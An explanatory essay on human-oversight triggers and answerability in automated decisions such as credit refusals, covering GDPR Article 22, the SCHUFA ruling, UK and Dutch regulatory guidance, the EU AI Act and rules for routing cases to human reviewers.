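# Human Intervention Triggers and Answerability in Automated Decisions

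## The two safeguards and the order in which they work

An automated decision is an outcome about a person or a case that software produces or largely determines, either by applying fixed rules or by using a model that learned patterns from past cases. Banks automate decisions about credit, welfare agencies automate decisions about benefits, and employers automate decisions about whom to interview. These organisations usually rely on two safeguards. An oversight trigger is a rule that says when a human must review, approve, change or stop a decision before or while it takes effect. Answerability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and justify the outcome afterwards to somebody who can question and judge the explanation.

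Suppose a self-employed courier asks her bank for a loan to replace her van. The bank uses a credit model bought from a software company. The model uses her income, debts and repayment history to produce a recommendation, which is to refuse. The bank requires a credit officer to look at any refusal of an existing customer before it goes out, so the system holds the letter and puts her case in an officer's queue. He has until the end of the next working day to confirm the refusal, change it or ask her for more documents. He confirms it. The system stores a decision record containing the model's output, what the officer had on his screen, what he did and the reason he typed, and the letter goes out.

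The courier complains that the missed payments in her file belong to somebody else with the same name. The bank's complaints department only restates the refusal, so she takes the matter to a financial ombudsman. The ombudsman asks for the record, questions the bank about it and finds that the officer's screen showed two addresses that did not match. The bank corrects the file, reconsiders the application and compensates her for the work she lost while she had no van.

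### What makes a rule a trigger

The bank's rule about refusals specifies what triggers it, who is called in, what power that person has, and how much time is allowed. A rule can lack any of these four while the organisation still believes it has human oversight.

Designers leave out the condition for a handover when they assume that software will hand over uncertain cases by itself. A system can register high uncertainty about a case and still issue its output, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. A handover happens only if somebody has built a mechanism for it. The person is missing when two overseers each assume that the other is watching. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found a risk of this kind when they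 wrote out the roles in a hiring process with two designated overseers. Overseers can also lack power and time. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Its advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

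The definition should list power separately because organisations can design the other elements without it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They describe an escalation pathway as specifying triggers, named parties and response times, and treat the authority to refuse, modify or replace an output as a separate mechanism. A bank could therefore have a fast, well-documented pathway that leads to an employee with no authority to reject or change the decision.

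The same review found that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews a decision, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. A survey of how companies run machine learning in production, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), still lists as open questions when human intervention should start, which cases should come first, and who should review them. Both findings concern published research, and a bank's internal manual may be more exact. But the vagueness is common enough in public assurances to have a name. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes the habit of offering "a human in the loop" as reassurance without examining what that person's oversight involves.

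Triggers differ mainly in their conditions. A category trigger responds to the kind of decision, such as every refusal of a benefit or, at the courier's bank, every refusal of an existing customer. A case trigger responds to a feature of one case, such as low confidence in the model's output. A system trigger pauses or stops the whole system, such as when its error rate passes a limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes much the same division in a design for software agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. It provides for human review at checkpoints fixed in advance, when uncertainty arises within a task, and when unusual behaviour or rising cost appears across the whole application. The review pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context and records the decision, and the action then resumes according to that decision, roughly as happened with the courier's letter.

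### What it means to answer for a decision

The standard account of the second safeguard comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to check whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman or a superior.

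This definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. If the bank published a full description of its credit model, that would be transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the bank publishes. The complaints department's reply informed the courier, but it also falls short because she could not make anyone justify the refusal or respond to her point about the name. The relationship had all its parts only when the ombudsman became involved, because the ombudsman could ask about the two addresses and judge the answer.

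Theorists have argued over the last element. Some would call a relationship accountable once it includes reporting, justification and debate. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from volunteering information because a sanction is possible, even if none is imposed. He nevertheless writes "consequences" where others write "sanctions", because in many countries an ombudsman secures redress without any formal power to punish, and because forums often approve of what they examine and may even reward it. The forum that judges need not be the one that enforces. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

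*An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" only for the first step, in which the actor gives reasons, while Chaturvedi and colleagues use it for the whole relation. The wider sense fits the loan case better, because reasons would not have changed the courier's situation if she could neither question them nor act on them.

Answering for an outcome also differs from having caused it, from deserving blame for it and from owing compensation for it. In everyday speech "who is responsible?" covers all of these, and in the loan they can come apart completely. A credit reference agency merged two people's files, and that error caused the refusal. Moral blame might fall on a manager at the bank who knew that officers had no time to open the files and set the daily target anyway. The bank, as a company, may be liable to the courier under consumer law. And the person who has to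 sit down with the ombudsman and explain could be the head of lending, who never saw the application and did nothing wrong. (The officer has a share in the causation as well, since the letter could not have gone out without him.)

Writers on AI law do not always separate accountability from liability. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that accountability requires unfair outcomes to result in liability. In their view, human oversight helps because software has no legal personality, so a court needs a natural person or company to hold liable. That is a real reason to involve humans, but it makes for too narrow a definition of accountability, since a forum that cannot award damages can still obtain an explanation and get a file corrected. It is also possible for somebody to pay without anyone explaining the decision, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call "punishment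 without proof". The employee who reviewed the case does not automatically owe outsiders an account either. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that under EU data protection law the organisation in control of the data answers for compliance, and its human reviewers act as its agents.

### In the loop, on the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the three usual terms for the human's role. A human in the loop, such as the credit officer, approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when exceptions arise, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

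Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial picture hides the causal difference that matters. On their definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. The human act helps constitute the decision, and they compare this role to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process yields a decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

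Suppose the bank changed its software so that the refusal letter went out at the end of the next working day *unless* the officer stopped it. His screen might show the same queue and buttons, but his role would have changed from constitutive to corrective. If he fell ill under the original rule, letters would pile up and applicants would wait, whereas under the new one every refusal would go out unread. Baum and Laux argue that approval and a time-limited veto differ in kind, although an older and influential scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels.

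The timing of the intervention also matters, and for Baum and Laux the test is whether it can happen before the individual decision takes effect, however long that takes. A supervisor who reads the log of refusals each week can have the model adjusted for future applicants but is too late to stop the courier's refusal, because the bank has already sent her letter. If the bank held all its letters until the weekly reading, the supervisor could still stop hers.

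An officer who clicks "approve" on every case is fully constitutive, since the bank cannot issue a refusal without his click. But if a plainly mistaken refusal were slipped into his queue, he would approve that too. His approval is necessary for every decision but makes no difference to the content of any of them. Baum and Laux accordingly reserve the title of overseer for someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene, if necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Being a required step in the process does not make the officer an overseer. He may lack the time or the authority, or he may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect the evidence against it.

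They go further and hold that oversight is corrective by definition, so an officer who both signs decisions and checks the system has two distinct roles, which can conflict. This is more contestable. Chaturvedi and colleagues count case-by-case review as a form of oversight if the reviewer critically examines the evidence, and an officer who withholds a signature prevents a bad refusal just as one who vetoes it does. On either view, the practical test is whether the officer would have responded differently to a wrong output, and counting clicks cannot show this. Even a near-total approval rate proves little by itself, because a careful officer would approve nearly all of an accurate model's outputs.

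The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under draft European Commission guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of that class if the person cannot in fact overturn the output. Organizations have an obvious incentive to add one, because EU data protection law restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

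### Before the harm and after it

In the courier's case, the trigger had to operate between the model's output and the letter. The EDPS treats that interval as the most consequential stage for human oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm. A trigger therefore requires attention and speed. Here, somebody had to notice the mismatched addresses by the next evening. Answerability comes later and can proceed more slowly. It requires evidence of what happened and a forum with the authority to demand that evidence and act on it.

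Strengthening one safeguard does not make the other unnecessary. If a bank dropped its reviewers and relied on a generous complaints process, compensation would not give the courier back a customer who had found another driver in the meantime. Many refused applicants would never complain, and some would not know that software had judged them. If the model was faulty, the bank would also keep refusing people until the first complaint was decided. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whom the EDPS quotes on public bodies' use of algorithms, argues more generally that remedies after the event are necessary but cannot be enough where the harm is vast in scale and possibly irreversible.

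Reviewers alone would not be enough either. The courier's officer had the right information, the power to act on it and a day to do so, but he missed the error. If the bank had not had to account to anyone for its decision, the error would have stayed in her file for the next lender to find. A policy of human oversight can also help an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for it, because having a reviewer looks like an answer to every objection. *Humanwashing* takes this point from Ben Green's work on government algorithms. Research has so far given the later stage less attention. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed dealt most with oversight and disclosure, and least with enforcement and redress.

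The order of the two safeguards is less strict in practice than on paper. Some human review happens only after the decision. Where EU law permits a solely automated decision, Levitina notes, the person concerned can often obtain human intervention on request and contest the outcome. A complaint then works much like a trigger, because it brings in a human who has the power to change the result. But it comes too late to prevent the first harm, and reopening a case does not oblige anyone to explain how it went wrong. Accountability can also affect a decision before it is made. Bovens classes it as retrospective but observes that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust beforehand. An officer who expects the ombudsman to read his note may check the addresses again.

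Some applicants never reach an officer. The bank's rule covered only existing customers, so a non-customer with the same muddled file would have received an automatic refusal, with no reviewer to question and no note to read. Only the person who decided that non-customers did not need a review could answer for that refusal.

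## Which decisions the law reserves for human involvement

The courier's bank chose to have an officer review refusals of existing customers and to send every other refusal out unread. In the European Union, a bank is not entirely free to make that choice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that are made by software alone. The explanatory notes at the front of the law give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore works as a category trigger, and it gave the non-customer with the same muddled file a legal claim to some human involvement, which the bank's own rule did not.

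### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22 applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

A legal effect changes somebody's rights or status, as the refusal of a benefit or a visa does. Similarly significant effects are harder to define. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has to apply the same phrase, and its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), directs organisations to consider the effect on a person's finances, job, health, education, housing and access to essential services. Automatically freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud may well qualify, whereas recommending a film on a video service usually does not. The same kind of decision can be serious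 for some people and trivial for others, and the ICO's view is that an organisation that cannot reliably tell the two groups apart should protect everybody. This is a good reason to use a category trigger, because the bank's software cannot identify which customers needed the frozen money for essentials such as rent.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023 that Article 22, although worded as a "right", lays down a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

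The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court, national laws that authorise automation must provide at least the same safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

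Article 22 therefore requires the organisation to involve a person before the decision takes effect, unless an exception applies. Under an exception, software may decide first, and a person steps in only when the applicant asks.

### When the score is the decision

The 2023 judgment arose after a lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that calculates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked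 the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision.

Each company could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee made the final decision. SCHUFA produced the score without human involvement but claimed that it made no decision. Noguera writes that companies in the market had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step. If SCHUFA made no decision, it did not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, and lenders generally do not know that logic, so nobody would have been able to explain the score to her.

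The Court held that the automated creation of a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It found the concept of a decision broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Court assessed the effect on OQ by relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

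The judgment treats the agency's scoring, rather than the lender's later action on the loan, as the decision. SCHUFA therefore needs its own exception and has to explain its logic to the people it scores. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a provision of German law on scoring supplied that exception, which the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted.

"Draws strongly" is imprecise. The Court set no percentage, and "almost all cases" described what German banks did rather than setting a minimum. A lender that refused two thirds of its low-scoring applicants and lent to the rest after a proper review would be a much harder case.

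It is also unclear how far a later, conscientious human review changes the legal position. According to a paper of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the judgment covers cases in which a human takes the final decision, provided that the outcome depends mainly on the score. Yet the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use software to select people for checks without a specific law, if a meaningful human assessment follows and the body has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand. The two positions are compatible if the result depends mainly on the human assessment and not on the flag. An inspector who investigates flagged taxpayers and clears many of them does not draw strongly on the flag, but the agency has to be able to show this. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged the regulator's concern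 that meaningful human intervention did not always follow its automated selections, or that the agency could not yet demonstrate that it did.

### One minute in Austria

In October 2023 a man in Austria applied online, through an agent, for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. He received an email welcoming him as a customer and, within a minute, another saying that the company had rejected him because of his credit rating. The supplier's system had requested his score from the credit agency KSV1870, whose higher scores indicate worse credit, and it apparently rejected anyone who scored 400 or higher. According to his complaint, his score was 403. When he protested, the agency recalculated the score and lowered it.

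Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the SCHUFA test and found that both companies had taken an automated decision. The supplier argued that the refusal had not significantly affected the man, since he had found another supplier. The authority rejected this argument because he had spent time and money and ended up with a worse contract, and because household energy is a basic need.

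The authority nevertheless reached different conclusions about the two companies. KSV1870 had no contract or prospective contract with the man, no consent from him and no law to rely on. It had therefore breached Article 22, and the authority forbade it to calculate scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents. The supplier could rely on the contract exception because the authority considered it economically unreasonable to check its 6,000 to 10,000 monthly applications manually. Using the lower figure and a deliberately modest 30 minutes per check, the authority calculated that this would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees. Both companies had failed to tell the man that the decision was automated and how it was made.

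The reasoning behind the staffing calculation gives a company a stronger case for doing without people the more decisions it automates. The authority also assumed a manual check of every applicant. A category trigger limited to refusals would take much less staff time. If the supplier refused one applicant in ten (an invented figure), spending half an hour on each refusal would take 300 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. The man's score of 403 was also right next to the cut-off, where a second look is most likely to matter.

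He got human intervention afterwards, and the authority found it sufficient. The supplier offered him a different tariff on 10 January 2024, nearly three months after the refusal, but he had already signed with a competitor. He objected that he could use his rights only after the damage was done. The authority answered that the provision works this way because people don't ask for a review of decisions in their favour.

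The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would settle the meaning of "necessary" in favour of companies. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and add that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The proposal changes nothing until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, so the text that the Court interpreted in SCHUFA still applies.

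Regulators have so far found it easier to penalize companies for failing to explain automated decisions than for automating them. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company 492,000 euros after its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) identifies the breach as the company's inadequate answers when those customers asked for reasons. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the answers as boilerplate. The commissioner did not fine the company for letting software decide the applications, and he reduced the penalty considerably because the company had worked to improve its process.

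### The United Kingdom turns the rule round

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

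A British energy supplier in the position of Unsere Wasserkraft would not have to show that automation was necessary for the contract. It would still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, as for any processing. It would also have to tell the applicant about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These four safeguards apply to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The threshold is the same as before, but meeting it used to trigger a prohibition and now triggers these duties.

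Two restrictions remain. An organisation that bases such a decision wholly or partly on sensitive data needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Organisations also may not make such decisions under the new legal basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved purposes that exempts them from the usual weighing of their interests against the person's.

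The ICO also reads the word "decision" to exclude some automation. On its reading, the system has to evaluate something about the person. If a shop decides which payment cards it takes and the till rejects the others, a human made the decision and the till merely applied it. The Dutch regulator's work on the subject expressly includes simple rule-based programs, so the Dutch analysis might cover a refusal that follows mechanically from a fixed rule, even if the British one does not.

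All this comes from guidance that the ICO's page still labels a draft, last updated on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that the ICO expected to finish in the summer. The articles are in force regardless of the guidance, but the ICO's account of meaningful involvement could still change.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Both the EU and the UK need a way to tell whether a human takes a real part in a decision or is only nominally involved. The UK statute now provides a partial test, calling a decision solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The GDPR has no such definition, so regulators have had to supply one.

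The ICO's draft sets out five criteria for a human reviewer, though the list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria apply to every decision, so an employer who spot-checks one automated rejection in twenty has human involvement only in that one. The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data for a decision does not count as involvement. The organisation should record what the person did.

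The Dutch approach is looser and more probing. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, states that it is not a checklist. It consists largely of questions under four headings: the human, the technology, the process and the governance. The regulator published the final version that July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes the same four-part structure.

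The first question in the draft is what the reviewer can contribute that the software cannot. An algorithm may flag an enormous sum as fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the applicant has a protected address. A reviewer can catch such errors only with access to information the algorithm did not use and the authority to act on it. The regulator warns that without these, the decision may remain solely automated despite the review. It also asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm.

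The regulator also considers the conditions reviewers work under. It sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily targets as a warning sign. It distinguishes formal authority from authority a reviewer can use, giving the example of a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change anything in the system. It suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject the output, as a starting point for further investigation.

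The ICO and the Dutch regulator both use the example of an employee who clocks in late. In the ICO's version, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch version, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day, a fact missing from the system's data. The ICO's criteria do not exclude such knowledge, but its example suggests that reviewing the data carefully can be enough.

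### Three hundred refusals a day

Suppose the bank puts one officer in charge of all its refusals, and he confirms 300 a day. In eight hours without a break, he has 96 seconds for each.

In the Austrian case, 6,000 applications a month come to about 300 per working day, and the Datenschutzbehörde thought checking them by hand would take about 18 people. Those people would have assessed each applicant from scratch. The bank's officer starts from a finished recommendation, so he can reasonably work faster than each of them, but he would have to be almost nineteen times as fast to get through them all.

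Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer meets the timing criterion, because the letters are held until he has reviewed the files. He may well have the necessary training, and his job description may give him the authority. But he doesn't have time to take the relevant data into account for every applicant. To catch the error in the courier's file, he would have had to compare the two addresses and work out what the mismatch meant. He cannot do that and read the repayment history in a minute and a half per file. If he studies 30 files properly and clicks through the other 270 that day, the 30 decisions have meaningful human involvement and the 270 are solely automated, because the criteria apply to each decision.

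The Dutch questions lead to a similar conclusion. They would include whether 300 is a target, who set it, what happens to an officer who manages only 80, and whether the bank's officer has ever phoned an applicant. The answers would probably defeat the bank's claim. His approval rate alone would not settle the matter, but the regulator's draft contains better tests. The bank could slip deliberately wrong outputs into his queue, or have him decide some cases before he sees the recommendation, and compare the results.

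The content of the refusals matters as well as their number. If all 300 applicants had left out a compulsory document, a glance would be enough. In the UK, such refusals might not even count as decisions by the system, by the same reasoning as for payment cards.

If the officer's work does not count as human involvement, a bank in the EU has to justify its 270 daily refusals under an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and give those applicants the information and later review that the exception requires. A British bank needs no exception but owes applicants the four safeguards. A bank that had assumed its officer's work counted would probably have done none of this.

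The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further into working conditions than either draft. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift, a task description that explicitly mentions overriding the system, and no other duties during oversight work. An officer with 300 files would fail the checklist on workload alone, though it is a tool for self-assessment and not a test of legal compliance.

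### California and the US federal government

The regulations on automated decisions that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 have a threshold similar to the European one. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

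This is close to the ICO's list, and the officer with 96 seconds would fail both on the requirement to analyse other relevant information. There is no separate requirement about time or workload. If the human involvement falls short, a business that makes significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare must give notice beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request, and generally let people opt out. It can avoid the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

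The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 defines AI used by US federal agencies as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had a year to adopt these practices, and their chief AI officers can waive them in particular cases.

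"Principal basis" is closer to "draws strongly" than to "solely", so an agency cannot take a system out of the high-impact class just by having an employee handle the output before the letter goes out. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, not banks or private employers.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also bases its requirements on what a system is used for, not on whether a human is absent from the decision. Besides credit models, its high-risk class generally includes systems that screen job applicants or help decide on public benefits. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use, with the aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

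The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must build it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The deployer, which uses the system to make decisions, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

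Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let its model refuse applicants by default and have overseers watch and intervene, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a switch rather than a gate. Complying with Article 14 therefore does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The courier's refusal could be issued under a compliant oversight arrangement and still be solely automated, because nobody reviewed it.

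The law requires human confirmation before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so a disagreement blocks the action. The EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person for a much wider range of decisions, including disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. For these it also recommends a documented tie-breaker, so that a disagreement still leads to a decision.

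The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

The high-risk duties are not yet enforceable. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, most of the legal requirement for human involvement comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

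### Does the threshold invite token reviewers?

It may well be cheaper for a bank to pay somebody to click "confirm" than to comply with the rules on solely automated decisions. If the click counts as human involvement, the bank needs no exception to those rules, and the applicant loses the specific rights they provide.

There is plenty of evidence of weak human involvement. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The Dutch draft quotes research by Ben Wagner on people who moderate content for a large social network after an algorithm has flagged it. These moderators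 are poorly paid and typically have a few seconds for each item, and Wagner concludes that they are employed partly to suggest human agency where there is very little.

Only Wagner's work addresses motive. An employer who relies too much on a hiring tool may be careless and never have heard of Article 22. The evidence therefore shows that token human involvement is common, but only suggests that the legal threshold causes it.

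Regulators do not accept a token reviewer as a way around the law. The EU guidelines on Article 22, which the Dutch draft quotes, state that "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If the reviewer could not have decided otherwise, the decision is still solely automated and the bank has broken the law. Under SCHUFA, a score on which lenders rely in almost all cases is itself a decision, even before a clerk sees it.

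This seems right as a statement of the law, but it can be hard to find out whether a human was really involved. In Austria the supplier admitted that no human had been, but the Datenschutzbehörde could also infer this from the timing, because nobody can check documents, query a database, decide and write a message in one minute. If an employee had clicked through the night's refusals the next morning, the timing would not have revealed the lack of review. The man would have received his email later and had less reason to complain. A regulator would then need override rates, time per case and the results of tests with planted errors, and it would have to think to ask for them.

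The British reform also gives employers less reason to pretend that a human is meaningfully involved, because admitting to solely automated decisions is easier than in the EU, where the organisation must also find an exception. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* sets out two options for employers: admit that they take solely automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or redesign the process so that the human involvement is meaningful. The drawback of the reform is that more people will get human involvement only after they have been refused, and only if they ask.

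Another solution is to drop the word "solely", as the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive does for consumer loans. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express their point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender cannot avoid this right by having a clerk approve the result without examining it. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, which must apply from 20 November 2026.

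The directive sets no standard for the quality of the review, so the reviewer could be as rushed as the first officer. The directive would not have helped the courier anyway, because it covers only people who borrow for private purposes and she wanted the van for her business.

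## How individual cases are sent to a human reviewer

The officer with 300 refusals a day could study perhaps 30 files properly. The other 270 are solely automated decisions under data protection law, but the law leaves the bank to decide which 30 the officer studies. The bank needs case triggers to make that choice.

Software applies these triggers, so it also determines which cases reviewers never see. Clyde (2021) makes this point about social networks in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. Software flags suspect posts for moderators and may remove other suspect posts without any human check. Moderators can correct a wrong flag, but they can do nothing about a harmful post that the software passed as harmless.

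### The triggers in use

A model that sorts applicants into good and bad risks usually computes a probability first. Its confidence is the probability of the more likely outcome, so a model that puts the chance of repayment at 0.30 recommends refusal with a confidence of 0.70. A low-confidence trigger sends every case below a chosen threshold to a person. This catches borderline applicants, for whom a phone call or another bank statement might settle the decision, but misses mistakes made with high confidence. The courier's merged file contained somebody else's missed payments, so a model that is good at recognising bad payers might have refused her with a confidence of 0.97.

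Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that a case is unusual. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give ambiguity and novelty as separate reasons for a model to decline a case. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), ambiguity means that the right answer is unclear, and novelty means that the model had little or no training data for such a case. The bank's model may still report 0.99 confidence for an applicant paid in a foreign currency, even if it has never processed one before. A trigger for unusual cases therefore measures how far an application lies from the training data. It catches this applicant but misses errors in ordinary-looking files such as the courier's.

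Triggers based on confidence can also send some groups to review far more often than others. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of selecting cases for review on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21 percent of the training data. When the methods sent about a tenth of all scans to review, they sent between 38 and 48 percent of scans from the rarer class. This extra review may be welcome in a hospital, but less so to a benefit claimant who waits three weeks for an official because his circumstances are unusual.

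Another kind of trigger is set off by conflicting or missing data. It would have caught the courier's case if the bank had programmed the software to compare the two addresses, but that comparison would also have flagged everybody who had recently moved. This kind of trigger also misses data that are wrong but consistent. If the credit agency had overwritten the courier's address along with her payment history, nothing in the file would have conflicted.

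A high-stakes trigger might cover loans above 50,000 euros. It catches expensive mistakes but misses those on smaller loans, even if the system repeats them thousands of times. An adverse-outcomes trigger covers decisions that go against the person, such as refusals. It misses mistaken approvals, such as loans that borrowers cannot repay, and borrowers seldom complain about these at the time.

A person affected by a decision can request a review, and may know something that the file lacks. The courier, for example, knew that the missed payments were not hers. This trigger misses everyone who does not ask, and it usually comes after the decision, like an appeal.

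Random sampling selects cases for review regardless of their features. An error that nobody anticipated is therefore as likely to be found as any other, though the chance is small because a bank can afford to sample only a small share of cases.

### When a review pays

C. K. Chow analysed the low-confidence trigger decades ago, in work that began with character-recognition machines. He gave the machine a "reject option", which let it decline to answer for a penalty c, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, for a choice between two outcomes, the machine should answer only if the probability of one of them exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers at a confidence of 0.88 and declines at 0.75. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c can vary from case to case.

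When a bank's model declines, the bank pays a reviewer, who may also be wrong. Let p be the model's confidence, L the loss from a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and h the share of cases that reviewers get wrong. If the bank follows the model, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays r for certain and loses a further L with probability h, so the expected cost is r + hL. Review is cheaper when

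r + hL < (1 − p)L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < 1 − h − r/L.

This is Chow's rule with c equal to h + r/L.

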